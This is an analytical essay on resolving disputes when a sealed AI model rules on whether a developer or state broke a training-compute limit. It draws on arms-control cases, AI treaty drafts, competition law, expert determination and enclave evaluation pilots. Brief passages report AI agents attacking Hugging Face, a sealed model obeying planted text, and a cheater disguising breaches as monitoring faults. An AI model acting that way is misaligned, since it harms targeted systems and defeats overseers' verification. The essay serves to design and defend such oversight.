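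The choice of default affects whether there will be anything to re-examine. Suppose the agreement requires both sides to keep their originals, and an appeal needs both sets. As before, the appeal clears 80% of innocent parties and 5% of guilty ones. Let m be the share of the full penalty that B suffers if the appeal can't go ahead:

- A guilty B that keeps its files can expect 95% of the penalty, so it gains by losing them if m is below 95%.
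- An innocent B can expect 20% of the penalty, so it gains by losing its files if m is below 20%.
- A may not know whether B cheated. Of the 28.8 breach verdicts in the running example, about 20 survive an appeal, or 69.5%. If A wants B to suffer as large a penalty as possible, A gains by losing its own files if m is above 69.5%.

| Default | m | A | A guilty B | An innocent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
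| The verdict stands | 100% | Gains by losing its files | Keeps its files | Keeps its files |
| The verdict lapses | 0% | Keeps its files | Gains by losing its files | Gains by losing its files |
| Limited measures | 30% | Keeps its files | Gains by losing its files | Keeps its files |

A guilty B keeps its files only if m is at least 95%, and A keeps its files only if m is at most 69.5%. No value of m meets both conditions, so however harsh or mild the limited measures are, at least one side will have a reason to lose its files.

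The default should therefore depend on whose files are missing. The verdict stands if B can't produce its originals and lapses if A can't, so neither gains by losing its own files. This holds even if A has planted text and knows that B is innocent, since an appeal would still leave A a 20% chance of keeping the verdict.

This rule is harsher than Rule 37(e) because it applies whether or not anyone intended the loss. Suppose an innocent B has a 2% chance of losing its files by accident. Its chance of receiving the full penalty rises from 20% to 21.6%. Keeping a second copy with an independent 2% risk of loss brings that down to about 20.03%. This small increase in risk seems worth accepting to avoid having to prove what A or B was thinking when a disk went missing.

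However, the rule gives each party a new motive to break into the other's archive, since each would benefit if the other's files disappeared. To reduce this risk, A and B could both deposit encrypted copies with a neutral party, and they should do so before the sealed model releases its verdict. Justice Stevens observed in *Youngblood* that the police had a strong interest in preserving the evidence when they lost it, because they were still looking for the attacker. A and B are in a similar position before the verdict, since either might need the files for an appeal.

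### When neither side is at fault

Sometimes nobody is to blame for the loss of evidence. A and B may have agreed to keep nothing, or someone may discover a hardware flaw after both have properly deleted their files. The better default then depends on how likely the verdict is to be wrong and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let H be the harm of fully penalizing an innocent party and C the harm of letting a cheat go. In the running example, letting all the breach verdicts stand penalizes 9.8 innocent parties, and letting them all lapse frees 19 guilty ones. Standing is the better policy if:

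9.8 × H < 19 × C

That is true if letting a cheat go is at least about half as bad as punishing an innocent party. If only one check in a thousand involves a real breach, letting a cheat go would have to be more than ten times as bad. If the check took place because there was already an even chance of a breach, letting a cheat go would have to be only about a hundredth as bad.

A and B could therefore make the default depend on the reason for the check. A breach verdict could stand if strong outside evidence had prompted the check, while a verdict from a routine check could justify only limited measures. The tribunal would have to judge the strength of that evidence without relying on the verdict, since A would otherwise call every check well founded.

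Limited measures deter less. At 30% of the penalty, the expected cost of cheating in the earlier example falls from $950 million to $285 million, and a party that expects to gain more than that may take the risk. Some measures partly make up for the weaker deterrence by making the next breach easier to detect. For example, B might have to accept more frequent checks and keep its logs longer, which would be a relatively small burden if B is honest.

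The measures also need an end date. With the inputs gone, B may never find evidence that clears it, so an order that lasted until B proved its innocence could last forever. The agreement could instead lift the restrictions after, say, six months of closer monitoring with no further sign of a breach.

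## How would states settle such a dispute under an arms-control agreement?

A court can usually make A and B accept a default like these if they are companies, but usually nobody can if they are states. But governments have spent decades disputing alleged breaches that one side couldn't prove or the other couldn't disprove. Four of those disputes are useful here because each had a different gap in the evidence.

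### Poison that several laboratories could test

In March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, fell critically ill with his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. It accused Russia of the attack, which Russia denied.

Both countries belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned such weapons since 1997. Its inspection rules entitle the inspected state to keep a portion of every sample and require at least two approved laboratories to do any off-site analysis. Britain invited inspectors from the treaty's body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to check its work. They took fresh samples and collected portions of those British officials had already taken. The laboratories found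 the same poison as the British, and the inspectors noted that it was very pure.

Splitting the samples therefore addressed the complaint that Britain's own laboratory had made a mistake or lied about the chemical. It couldn't show who had put the poison there, and the OPCW's summary didn't name a culprit. Russia wanted a joint investigation, but the OPCW's Executive Council rejected this by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats, and Russia still denies the attack.

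During the row, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical, BZ, in the samples. The OPCW replied that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample its own staff had prepared to test the laboratories. A and B could also mistake a control for a real finding if they mixed invented cases with real ones to check the sealed model. They should record beforehand which cases are invented, and each should hold a commitment to that list. A full log in escrow would be their nearest equivalent to a split sample, because a second model could be given exactly the same inputs as the first.

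### Papers that Iran could not keep

In 2005, the United States gave the IAEA documents that reportedly came from an Iranian laptop. They described work on a uranium compound, tests of high explosives, and a redesign of a missile's nose, apparently to carry a nuclear warhead. The agency called these the "alleged studies". Iran called the documents forgeries, but promised in 2007 to give its assessment once it received them.

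The IAEA showed Iranian officials some of the material in 2008, but it had received much of it only in electronic form and had no permission to hand over copies. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, asked the states that had supplied the material to let him share more. In its written reply, Iran accepted that some details were accurate but said they concerned civilian or conventional military work. Iranian officials also objected that anyone can fabricate an electronic file.

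The agency compared the documents with information from more than ten other states and with its own findings, and in 2011 it judged them credible overall. In December 2015, it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, but that the work hadn't gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some technical skills. The agency's board of governors then closed the matter as part of that year's nuclear deal. Iran hadn't accepted the finding, but by then the governments concerned cared more about securing the deal than about getting Iran to admit to the work.

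B could raise the same objection if A's inputs included messages that A's spies claimed to have intercepted, since a commitment wouldn't show that B's engineers had written them. The sealed environment could run the one-bit test described earlier, leaving out only those messages. If the verdict changed, it would depend on messages that B calls forged, and A would need independent evidence that they were genuine.

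### The missile without a name

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing one, but didn't say which. American officials said they had privately given Russia enough information to identify the missile, and that revealing more might expose how they had tracked the tests. Russia replied that it couldn't answer such a vague charge.

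In late 2017, the United States published the missile's name, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged the missile but said it could fly only 480 kilometres.

American officials didn't publicly explain until November 2018 how they thought Russia had broken the treaty, a month after President Trump announced that he would leave it. They said Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land, and had then flown it a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test looked permissible, but together they gave Russia a banned weapon. In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign officers. The Americans stayed away, arguing that nobody could determine the missile's range from a static display. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001. The United States withdrew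 in August 2019.

The question of whether B did one run or two has the same structure, since each of B's jobs may be within the limit while the two together exceed it. Releasing the name "9M729" sooner would not have settled the missile's range, but it would have shortened by years the argument over which missile it was. If the sealed model releases only "breach by B", a guilty B can claim, as Russia did, not to know what A is talking about. Both A and an innocent B therefore benefit if the verdict names the jobs.

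### Weapons that no longer existed

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to surrender them for destruction under international supervision. Iraq hid some of them. That summer, it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, along with many of the records. When it admitted this the following year, inspectors had no reliable way to count what it had destroyed.

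In January 2003, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, was still asking Iraq about its anthrax. Iraq said it had made 8,500 litres and destroyed them in 1991, but had little evidence for the amount and no convincing evidence of the destruction. It offered to measure the traces in the soil at the dump site. Blix told the Security Council in March that even a good measurement would be open to interpretation. About two weeks later, the United States and its allies invaded. In 2004, the American-led search team reported finding no stockpiles and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

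Iraq had lied for years, so the inspectors had good reason to doubt it. But some governments wrongly treated the missing proof of destruction as evidence that the weapons still existed. The lesson for B is never to destroy anything alone. The joint erasure of the sealed model's inputs avoids this mistake because both sides watch it. If a ruling later orders B to delete a model that it shouldn't have trained, A's inspectors should watch the deletion too, and B should keep the training logs afterwards.

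### Why no court has the last word

Arms-control disputes tend to follow the same steps. The accuser raises its concern in private, then formally asks for clarification. If the treaty allows it, inspectors visit. Governments then decide what should follow, and a state that is still dissatisfied can withdraw from the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has some of the strictest rules for the early steps of a dispute. A state that receives a request for clarification must answer within ten days, but the deadline can't force a useful answer. When 45 states asked Russia in 2021 about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, Russia replied with questions of its own. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. *Verifying International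 Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes, citing a 2021 source, that nobody had ever carried out such an inspection.

Courts play little part because the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, can rule only on states that have consented. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, both sides have to agree before a dispute goes to the court. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement does provide for arbitration, with one exception. The arbitrators may not review the finding a state would most want to contest, which is a finding by the agency's board that the agency can't verify that the state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons.

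Governments have reasons to keep these disputes out of court. Few would let judges decide whether to go on tolerating a rival's weapons program, and fewer would show those judges what their spies had found. Judges also couldn't enforce their ruling. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and any AI agreement worth having would probably include at least two of those five.

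States also prefer to do their own checking. *Who Watches?* (2026), from a short research project at Uppsala University by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Of the 61 mechanisms in agreements between two sides, 58 had the parties inspect each other. In agreements with more members, just over half of the mechanisms did, and the rest relied on a body the treaty created or on an outside organization.

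International bodies ran only 21% of all the mechanisms, but they ran 9 of the 13 for challenges by one state against another. That is a small sample, and it doesn't show how often states used each mechanism, but it makes sense that an accused state would rather admit a neutral team than its accuser's. Treaties between two states usually have no neutral body. A and B would need at least a small one for disputes, even if the sealed model did all the routine checking.

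### What the AI proposals provide

Baker and colleagues come closest to a procedure for disputed findings, listing increasingly severe responses to evidence that is suspicious but inconclusive. The state doing the checking first asks for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. It can then sample more of the suspicious site's work or interview more of its staff. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear plant recount its whole stock.

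If that isn't enough, the automated tests can release more information, but a test that releases a few kilobytes instead of a yes or no could leak an algorithm. The states can also let more people read the records, starting with employees of the accused state who may already have access, and eventually let the other side's inspectors read the accused state's code. In extreme cases, the accused state might have to switch off its clusters during the investigation.

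The list has no deadlines and doesn't specify who decides when one step has failed and the next should begin. It also gives the accused state no way to challenge a decision.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, proposes a procedure in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. An accused state would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A 15-member Executive Council could then take up the case. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. A majority could order a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each state would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

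The draft uses human inspectors, approved by both the accused state and its accuser, instead of an AI auditor whose memory is wiped. The inspectors must take "absolute care" with secrets, but this does not answer Harack's objection to human inspectors. The draft would also let the new agency re-run declared work at its own facility. That would require mutually trusted computers, which Scher and Thiergart thought would be very hard to provide.

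If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. A state may also take these actions on its own as a last resort if it has "credible evidence", and the council reviews them afterwards. The draft doesn't define credible evidence or provide an appeal against a finding of violation. It also doesn't require an accused council member to abstain, or anyone to preserve the evidence. In the running example, 34% of breach verdicts are false, so a verdict alone should never justify an attack.

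If the agency decides that a declared training run broke the treaty, one clause requires it to give every member enough information to judge whether that is true. This would protect B from a secret accusation, but it would be difficult to combine with a sealed model because it might expose the records that B had sealed.

The draft's definitions would also change the argument over B's two jobs. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and limits post-training (further training of an existing model) to 10²³. Suppose each of B's jobs used 6 × 10²³. If they were one run, its total of 1.2 × 10²⁴ was over the main limit. If they were two, the second was probably post-training and used six times the amount allowed. B would lose either way, so the clearer rule would remove a dispute that no appeals procedure could resolve, and a sealed model wouldn't have to interpret any engineer's chat.

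*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a longer MIRI proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), starts with an Executive Council of just the United States and China. That is politically realistic, but it makes disputes harder to decide. If the council decides by majority, both members must agree, so the accused state can block any inspection of itself.

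### Was it cheating or a fault?

Before A accuses B, someone has to find out what set off the alarm. If a file no longer matches its hash, for example, the mismatch looks the same whether B swapped the file, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software mishandled an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and proposes to solve it through agreed steps of increasing disclosure.

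But disclosure can't always establish whether the cause was error or malice. In Iraq's case, the evidence that would have shown whether it was being honest no longer existed. A and B should therefore allow a third finding, "unresolved", and agree on its consequences in advance.

Tolerating faults also makes cheating easier to hide in the way Cankaya warns about. B could secretly build a copy of the monitoring system and practice on it until the cheating looked like a familiar malfunction.

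As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an honest B sets off 30 false alarms a year on average, all from independent faults, and a cheating B sets off five more. If A only counts alarms and investigates at 40 or more, it will wrongly investigate an honest B in about 5% of years and catch a cheating B in only 22%.

Now suppose both sides examine every alarm and find an innocent cause for 90% of the real faults, while B passes off one in five of its cheating alarms as a fault. An honest B is left with three unexplained alarms a year on average, and a cheating B with seven. If A investigates whenever seven or more alarms are unexplained, it investigates an honest B in about 3% of years and catches a cheating B in 55%. The disclosures more than double A's chance of catching a cheating B and slightly reduce the burden on an honest one.

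A patient cheater can still stay below the threshold. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest partial penalties, so that a state can't build a serious violation out of several ambiguous ones. For example, each unexplained alarm might add two days of inspections for B. An honest B would face about six extra days a year and a cheating B about 14, and nobody would have to prove intent.

### If A and B were states

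Suppose the sealed model outputs "breach by B" and sends B the finding that job 3,107 continued job 2,954. A and B have a standing commission with an equal number of members from each side and a chair from a third state. They might agree on the following steps. The five-day clarification period comes from the MIRI draft, and the other periods are illustrative.

| Step | Who acts | What B discloses | If B refuses |
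|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification, days 1–5 | B answers the commission | Its explanation of the two jobs | The next step begins at once |
| Fault check, days 6–12 | Technicians from both sides | Access to the sealed machine, for a replay and a second model | The verdict stands for now, and extra monitoring starts |
| Wider sealed inquiry, days 13–30 | Sealed models that both sides have approved | Records from the surrounding weeks, read only by the models | The commission records a procedural breach |
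| Human inspection, days 31–60 | Inspectors from states that both sides accept | Interviews, a site visit and selected files | B must offer another way to answer the question, or commit a procedural breach |
| Finding, by day 75 | The chair, after hearing both sides | Nothing new | The chair decides on the existing evidence |
| Consequences | The two governments | Whatever they negotiate | A may impose agreed penalties or withdraw |

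The parties replay the run early to check for faults, because this takes little effort and reveals almost no confidential information. If the replay gives a different answer, something went wrong with the machine or the record of the run, and the parties can start again before anyone has made a public accusation. They involve people only later, because people can't be made to forget the confidential information they see.

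A state's refusal to cooperate shouldn't count as proof of the original charge. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a state refuses, as in nuclear inspections, or that a treaty could make the refusal itself a violation. The second option is safer because B may have military secrets in the same building. The running example has 19 guilty and 9.8 innocent parties. If 80% of the guilty and 40% of the innocent would refuse human inspectors, a refusal raises the chance of guilt only from 66% to about 80%.

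The Chemical Weapons Convention has a rule that could make refusals more informative. An inspected state may cover sensitive equipment or keep inspectors out of certain rooms, but it must then make every reasonable effort to address their concern by other means. If only 5% of innocent parties refused under a similar rule, a refusal would raise the chance of guilt to 97%.

If A won't produce its own originals, the verdict should lapse, as under the default rule for missing files. A might use accusations to slow B down, especially if B has to stop work during the inquiry. At $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, idling B's 10,000 chips for 30 days would cost $14.4 million. The agreement could require A to pay that sum if the chair finds no breach.

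The chair can state what happened but can't punish anyone. Two powerful states probably wouldn't accept a chair who could. The chair still helps, because other governments could see an independent finding before choosing sides, whereas in the INF dispute they had to decide whether to believe American intelligence.

The timetable is optimistic, because the INF dispute lasted about six years and the alleged studies case took ten. If the keyholders destroy the log after 90 days, it would be gone long before a dispute like these ended. Any formal complaint should therefore stop the deletion of the log and of both sides' originals. But ten years of storage would carry the 18% risk of a leak calculated earlier, so some states might reasonably prefer to let the case lapse after a year or two.

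If B rejects the finding, it can leave the agreement. The INF Treaty required six months' notice. MIRI's draft requires twelve, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A state that is leaving to train larger models seems unlikely to do that voluntarily. The other members would have to enforce the clause with threats, which would start to make a dispute between rival powers dangerous.

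### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have no agreement to limit AI training, so they have nothing yet for a sealed model to judge, but they have started to discuss AI. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit on September 25, both governments announced a direct channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. The White House statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese statement refers to "AI".

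In a speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries were setting up the channel and that he expected them to compare methods of testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what should happen after an alert. By the end of November, public reports still showed no sign that the promised exchange had taken place, unless the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen counts.

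Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at that meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. If one side accused the other of breaking the agreement, the two governments would first have to settle what they had promised.

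The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to have modest uses. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a government might send an alert if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. Both governments would first need to require their companies to report such incidents, and then agree on a threshold for sharing them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides the possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks. A government that received an alert would have to work out which kind it faced, and neither side has announced a procedure for that.

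## How would AI developers settle such a dispute between themselves?

Companies can't abandon an agreement as easily as states can. If B refuses to pay, A can sue, and a court can seize B's assets. Courts can also compel disclosure. In American trade-secret cases, judges often order a company to hand over files under a protective order, which lets the opponent's outside lawyers and experts, but not its engineers, read them. If B accuses A of forging its logs, people may read A's originals after all.

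Courts also limit what A can collect. The UK Supreme Court held in *Cavendish Square v. Makdessi* (2015) that a sum owed for breach is unenforceable if it is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. American courts generally ask whether the sum was a reasonable forecast of the loss. In the earlier example, a $1 billion cost of being caught deterred cheating. A sum that large might fail both tests, because A would struggle to show that B's extra computing did it nearly that much harm.

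### Competition law may void the limit itself

A competition lawyer would see two rivals who agree to train smaller models as limiting output or innovation. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids competitors to agree to limit "technical development" and makes such agreements void. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the companies hadn't fixed any prices. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

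A good purpose is not a reliable defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. A and B would have more room to agree on common safety tests than on a cap on computing.

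A sealed model eases competition authorities' worry about rivals learning each other's plans, because a four-way verdict reveals very little of them. But it can't make an illegal cap enforceable. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Eco Swiss v. Benetton* (1999) that a national court that would annul arbitration awards on public-policy grounds must also annul one that breaches the EU's competition rules. B could therefore lose on the facts and still have the award annulled by arguing that the cap was illegal from the start.

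American companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter doesn't stop customers or other rivals from suing. A law that imposed the cap, or expressly allowed it, would be much safer for both companies.

### What developers have promised so far

No developers have publicly agreed with each other to limit their training runs. The nearest thing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text signed in September 2026 by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing (Business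 Standard, *US AI accord*). Google, for example, has agreed to be checked but has made no promise that Meta could enforce. Published accounts of the accord describe no procedure for a company that thinks another has broken it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team has six people and no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

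OpenAI signed up four assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover disputes between OpenAI and its assessors, not between developers. For example, under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Nobody rules on who is right, so readers have to judge for themselves.

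These evaluators would have trouble answering A and B's question. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack. If the best evidence of whether there was one run or two is an engineer's Slack message, the evaluators won't see it. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments.

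None of these arrangements uses a sealed model as referee, and none gives one developer a way to contest a finding about another. However, investigators recently used AI to work out what had happened from a developer's records. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they reported had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, who found that the agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident. Greenblatt could read the agents' reports, but B would have only a one-word verdict and no inputs, so it couldn't find such errors.

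### A binding answer without reasons

Expert determination is the closest legal form to a sealed verdict. Two parties agree that a surveyor, accountant or engineer will answer a specific question and that the answer will bind them. The expert needn't hold a hearing, and needn't give reasons unless the contract requires them.

English courts rarely interfere. In *Campbell v. Edwards* (1975), a landlord and a tenant had a surveyor fix the price at which the landlord would take back a flat, and he set it at £10,000. The landlord then obtained two other valuations, of £3,500 and £1,250, but the Court of Appeal still held the landlord to the first. Lord Denning said that an honest valuation binds the parties even if it is mistaken, though fraud or collusion would undo it.

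*Jones v. Sherwood Computer Services* (1989) set the modern test. Two firms of accountants had disagreed over which sales counted towards the price of a company, and a third firm decided the matter without giving reasons. The Court of Appeal refused to reopen the decision. It held that an expert's answer doesn't bind the parties if the expert materially departed from the instructions, for example by valuing the wrong number of shares or shares in the wrong company. In *Nikko Hotels v. MEPC* (1991), a judge said that an expert's answer binds the parties even if the expert reached it in the wrong way, as long as it answers the right question.

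Two later cases closely resemble a dispute about software. In *Shell UK v. Enterprise Oil* (1999), an expert helping to divide up a North Sea oil field used a different mapping program from the one the parties had specified, and the judge held that his determination wasn't binding. In *Veba Oil v. Petrotrade* (2001), inspectors measured the density of a cargo of gasoil with a newer and more precise test than the one named in the contract, and the Court of Appeal held that this released the parties from the result. A material departure from the instructions has this effect even if following them would have given the same answer.

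### What would count as a departure by a model?

A human expert's instructions may be a two-page letter, whereas the sealed model's would include the prompt, the weights, the settings and the list of input files. An attestation certificate would record most of these exactly. The English rule would then probably treat B's complaints as follows, although no English court appears to have decided whether a model can serve as an expert.

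| B's complaint | Probable result | What B would need |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of the model ran | Not binding, even if both versions answer "breach" | The certificate |
| The prompt defines a run differently from the contract | Not binding, because the model answered the wrong question | The prompt and the contract |
| The model misread a date | Binding | Nothing would help |
| The model ignored a rule in the prompt | Unclear | The model's reasoning |
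| The model obeyed a line that A had planted | Not binding, because of A's fraud | A's file |

Attestation therefore gives B its strongest case on the points that matter least to whether the conclusion is correct. B could escape a correct finding because of a driver update that changed nothing, but would still be bound by a wrong finding based on a misread date. A and B can avoid the first result by listing the changes that count as material, but they can fix the second only by writing a right of appeal into the contract.

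The fourth row is the hardest. Suppose the prompt tells the model to ignore pauses shorter than seven days, and the model counts a three-day pause against B. An accountant who did that would arguably have departed from her instructions. But the certificate shows only that the model received the rule, so B would need the model's reasoning from an escrowed log. Even then, A could argue that the model tried to apply the rule and made a mistake.

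Many contracts make an expert's answer final "save for manifest error". The court in *Veba* described such errors as blunders so obvious that nobody could disagree about them. That exception helps B little if B can see only the word "breach".

A and B may well be American companies. Courts in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, draw a similar line between experts and arbitrators. In *Penton v. Informa* (2018), a Delaware judge treated an accounting firm as an expert with a narrow factual question to answer, although it was settling a dispute about money.

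### Why not call it arbitration?

The great advantage of arbitration is that courts in more than 170 countries will enforce a foreign arbitration award under the New York Convention of 1958. To enforce an expert's answer, A first has to sue B for breach of contract.

Arbitration also gives the loser rights that a sealed verdict can't easily satisfy. Article V of the Convention lets a court refuse to enforce an award if the losing party was "unable to present his case". In *Kanoria v. Guinness* (2006), the English Court of Appeal refused enforcement against a man who had never learned what the case against him was. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, held three years later that AF had to be told enough to answer the allegations against him. If B knows only that the verdict was "breach by B", it could make much the same argument.

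A would reply that B had agreed to the procedure. That argument might succeed in some countries, but in England each party's right to a reasonable opportunity to put its case is mandatory, so A and B couldn't waive it in an arbitration held there. Article V also covers an arbitration that departed from the agreed procedure, which resembles the rule for experts.

| | Expert determination | Arbitration |
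|---|---|---|
| Must B hear A's case? | No, unless the contract requires it | Yes |
| Must there be reasons? | Only if the contract requires them | Usually, unless the parties agree otherwise |
| Can the decision-maker compel evidence? | No | Yes, often with a court's help |
| Can A enforce the result abroad? | Only after winning a lawsuit or an arbitration | Yes, under the Convention |

A and B could combine expert determination with arbitration. The sealed model would act as an expert and decide only whether there was a breach, and human arbitrators would decide whether B owes money as a result. The arbitrators would examine the certificate, the prompt and the handling of the appeal, and B could argue fully about all three without anyone reading A's logs. Courts might still disregard the label "expert" if the model in practice decided the entire case.

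### The first AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association and its international division already offer an AI that drafts awards. They launched it on November 3, 2025, for two-party construction disputes decided only on documents (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Both sides must opt in, and according to the lawyer Dominic Sinnott, the tool is open only to arbitrations begun after the launch date. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards.

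The AI reads the submissions, identifies the issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, edits it where necessary and issues the award. According to the association's fact sheet (AAA-ICDR, 2025), the AI does not decide cases on its own.

There are few results to learn from. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) says that the tool hadn't produced its first award by March 2026. The fact sheet claims cost savings of more than 35% and time savings of 20% to 25%, but it predates the launch, so these figures can't come from awards in real cases. Nobody has yet tested such an award in court. A commentary published by Alvarez & Marsal (2026) identifies due process and enforcement under the New York Convention as the main legal difficulties.

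The tool's main safeguard is its human reviewer, and A and B couldn't use one without letting a person read their logs. Unlike A and B, two builders in a dispute have already exchanged documents, so the loser can point to the invoice that the AI misread.

### What the OpenMined test did and didn't settle

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried the machinery with the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the steps. Each organization published a mock version of its secret asset, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote test code against the mocks, and both organizations reviewed and approved it. The real model and questions then went over encrypted channels to a sealed machine with an Nvidia H100 chip. The machine ran the code, sent the result to the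 researcher and shut down. Both organizations could consult a shared log of every action in the project.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. The machine ran for 71 seconds of that time, and people spent the rest reviewing and approving.

The "secret" model in the demonstration was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the test didn't achieve its main goal of protecting two organizations' actual secrets. Harack is therefore too generous when he describes the demonstration as a run on private data and thinks the approach could be applied at scale today.

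Google DeepMind and its partners came closer in a pilot announced in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). They tested a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on unpublished safety questions. Google couldn't see the questions, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), describes the gaps: the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code, Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report, and the machine was in Google's cloud.

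The evaluators knew about the uninspected code and accepted it, which was reasonable for a cooperative test. But B would raise these points if it lost a billion-dollar dispute that was decided on a machine in A's cloud, with a certificate from A's own service.

Both tests evaluated an AI, and neither had a model read two rivals' records and judge between them. The 2024 team measured trust, ease of use and how long approvals took. Nobody had a reason to reject the result, plant a misleading line or withhold a file, and nobody tested an appeal after the machine shut down. In the pilot with Google's model, staff at AVERI, one of the evaluators, judged the model's answers themselves and could look at them again.

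### A clause for A and B

The clause below assumes that a competition authority or a statute has cleared the cap. The periods are illustrative.

1. **Records.** Before the run, each side exchanges commitments to its records and deposits an encrypted copy with a neutral archive. It keeps the key and the salts for 12 months. The sealed machine wipes its inputs before it releases the verdict. A thin log with the model's reasoning stays in escrow for 90 days, or until any challenge or arbitration ends. Both sides keep the prompt, the verdict and the certificate permanently.
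2. **Verdict.** Both sides receive the verdict. B alone also receives the numbers of the jobs concerned and the main reason, chosen from the agreed list.
3. **Challenge.** B may challenge a verdict of breach once, within 14 days. Otherwise it becomes final.
4. **Access.** Within seven days of a challenge, each side unlocks its deposit for the sealed machine. If B fails to do so, the verdict stands. If A fails, it lapses.
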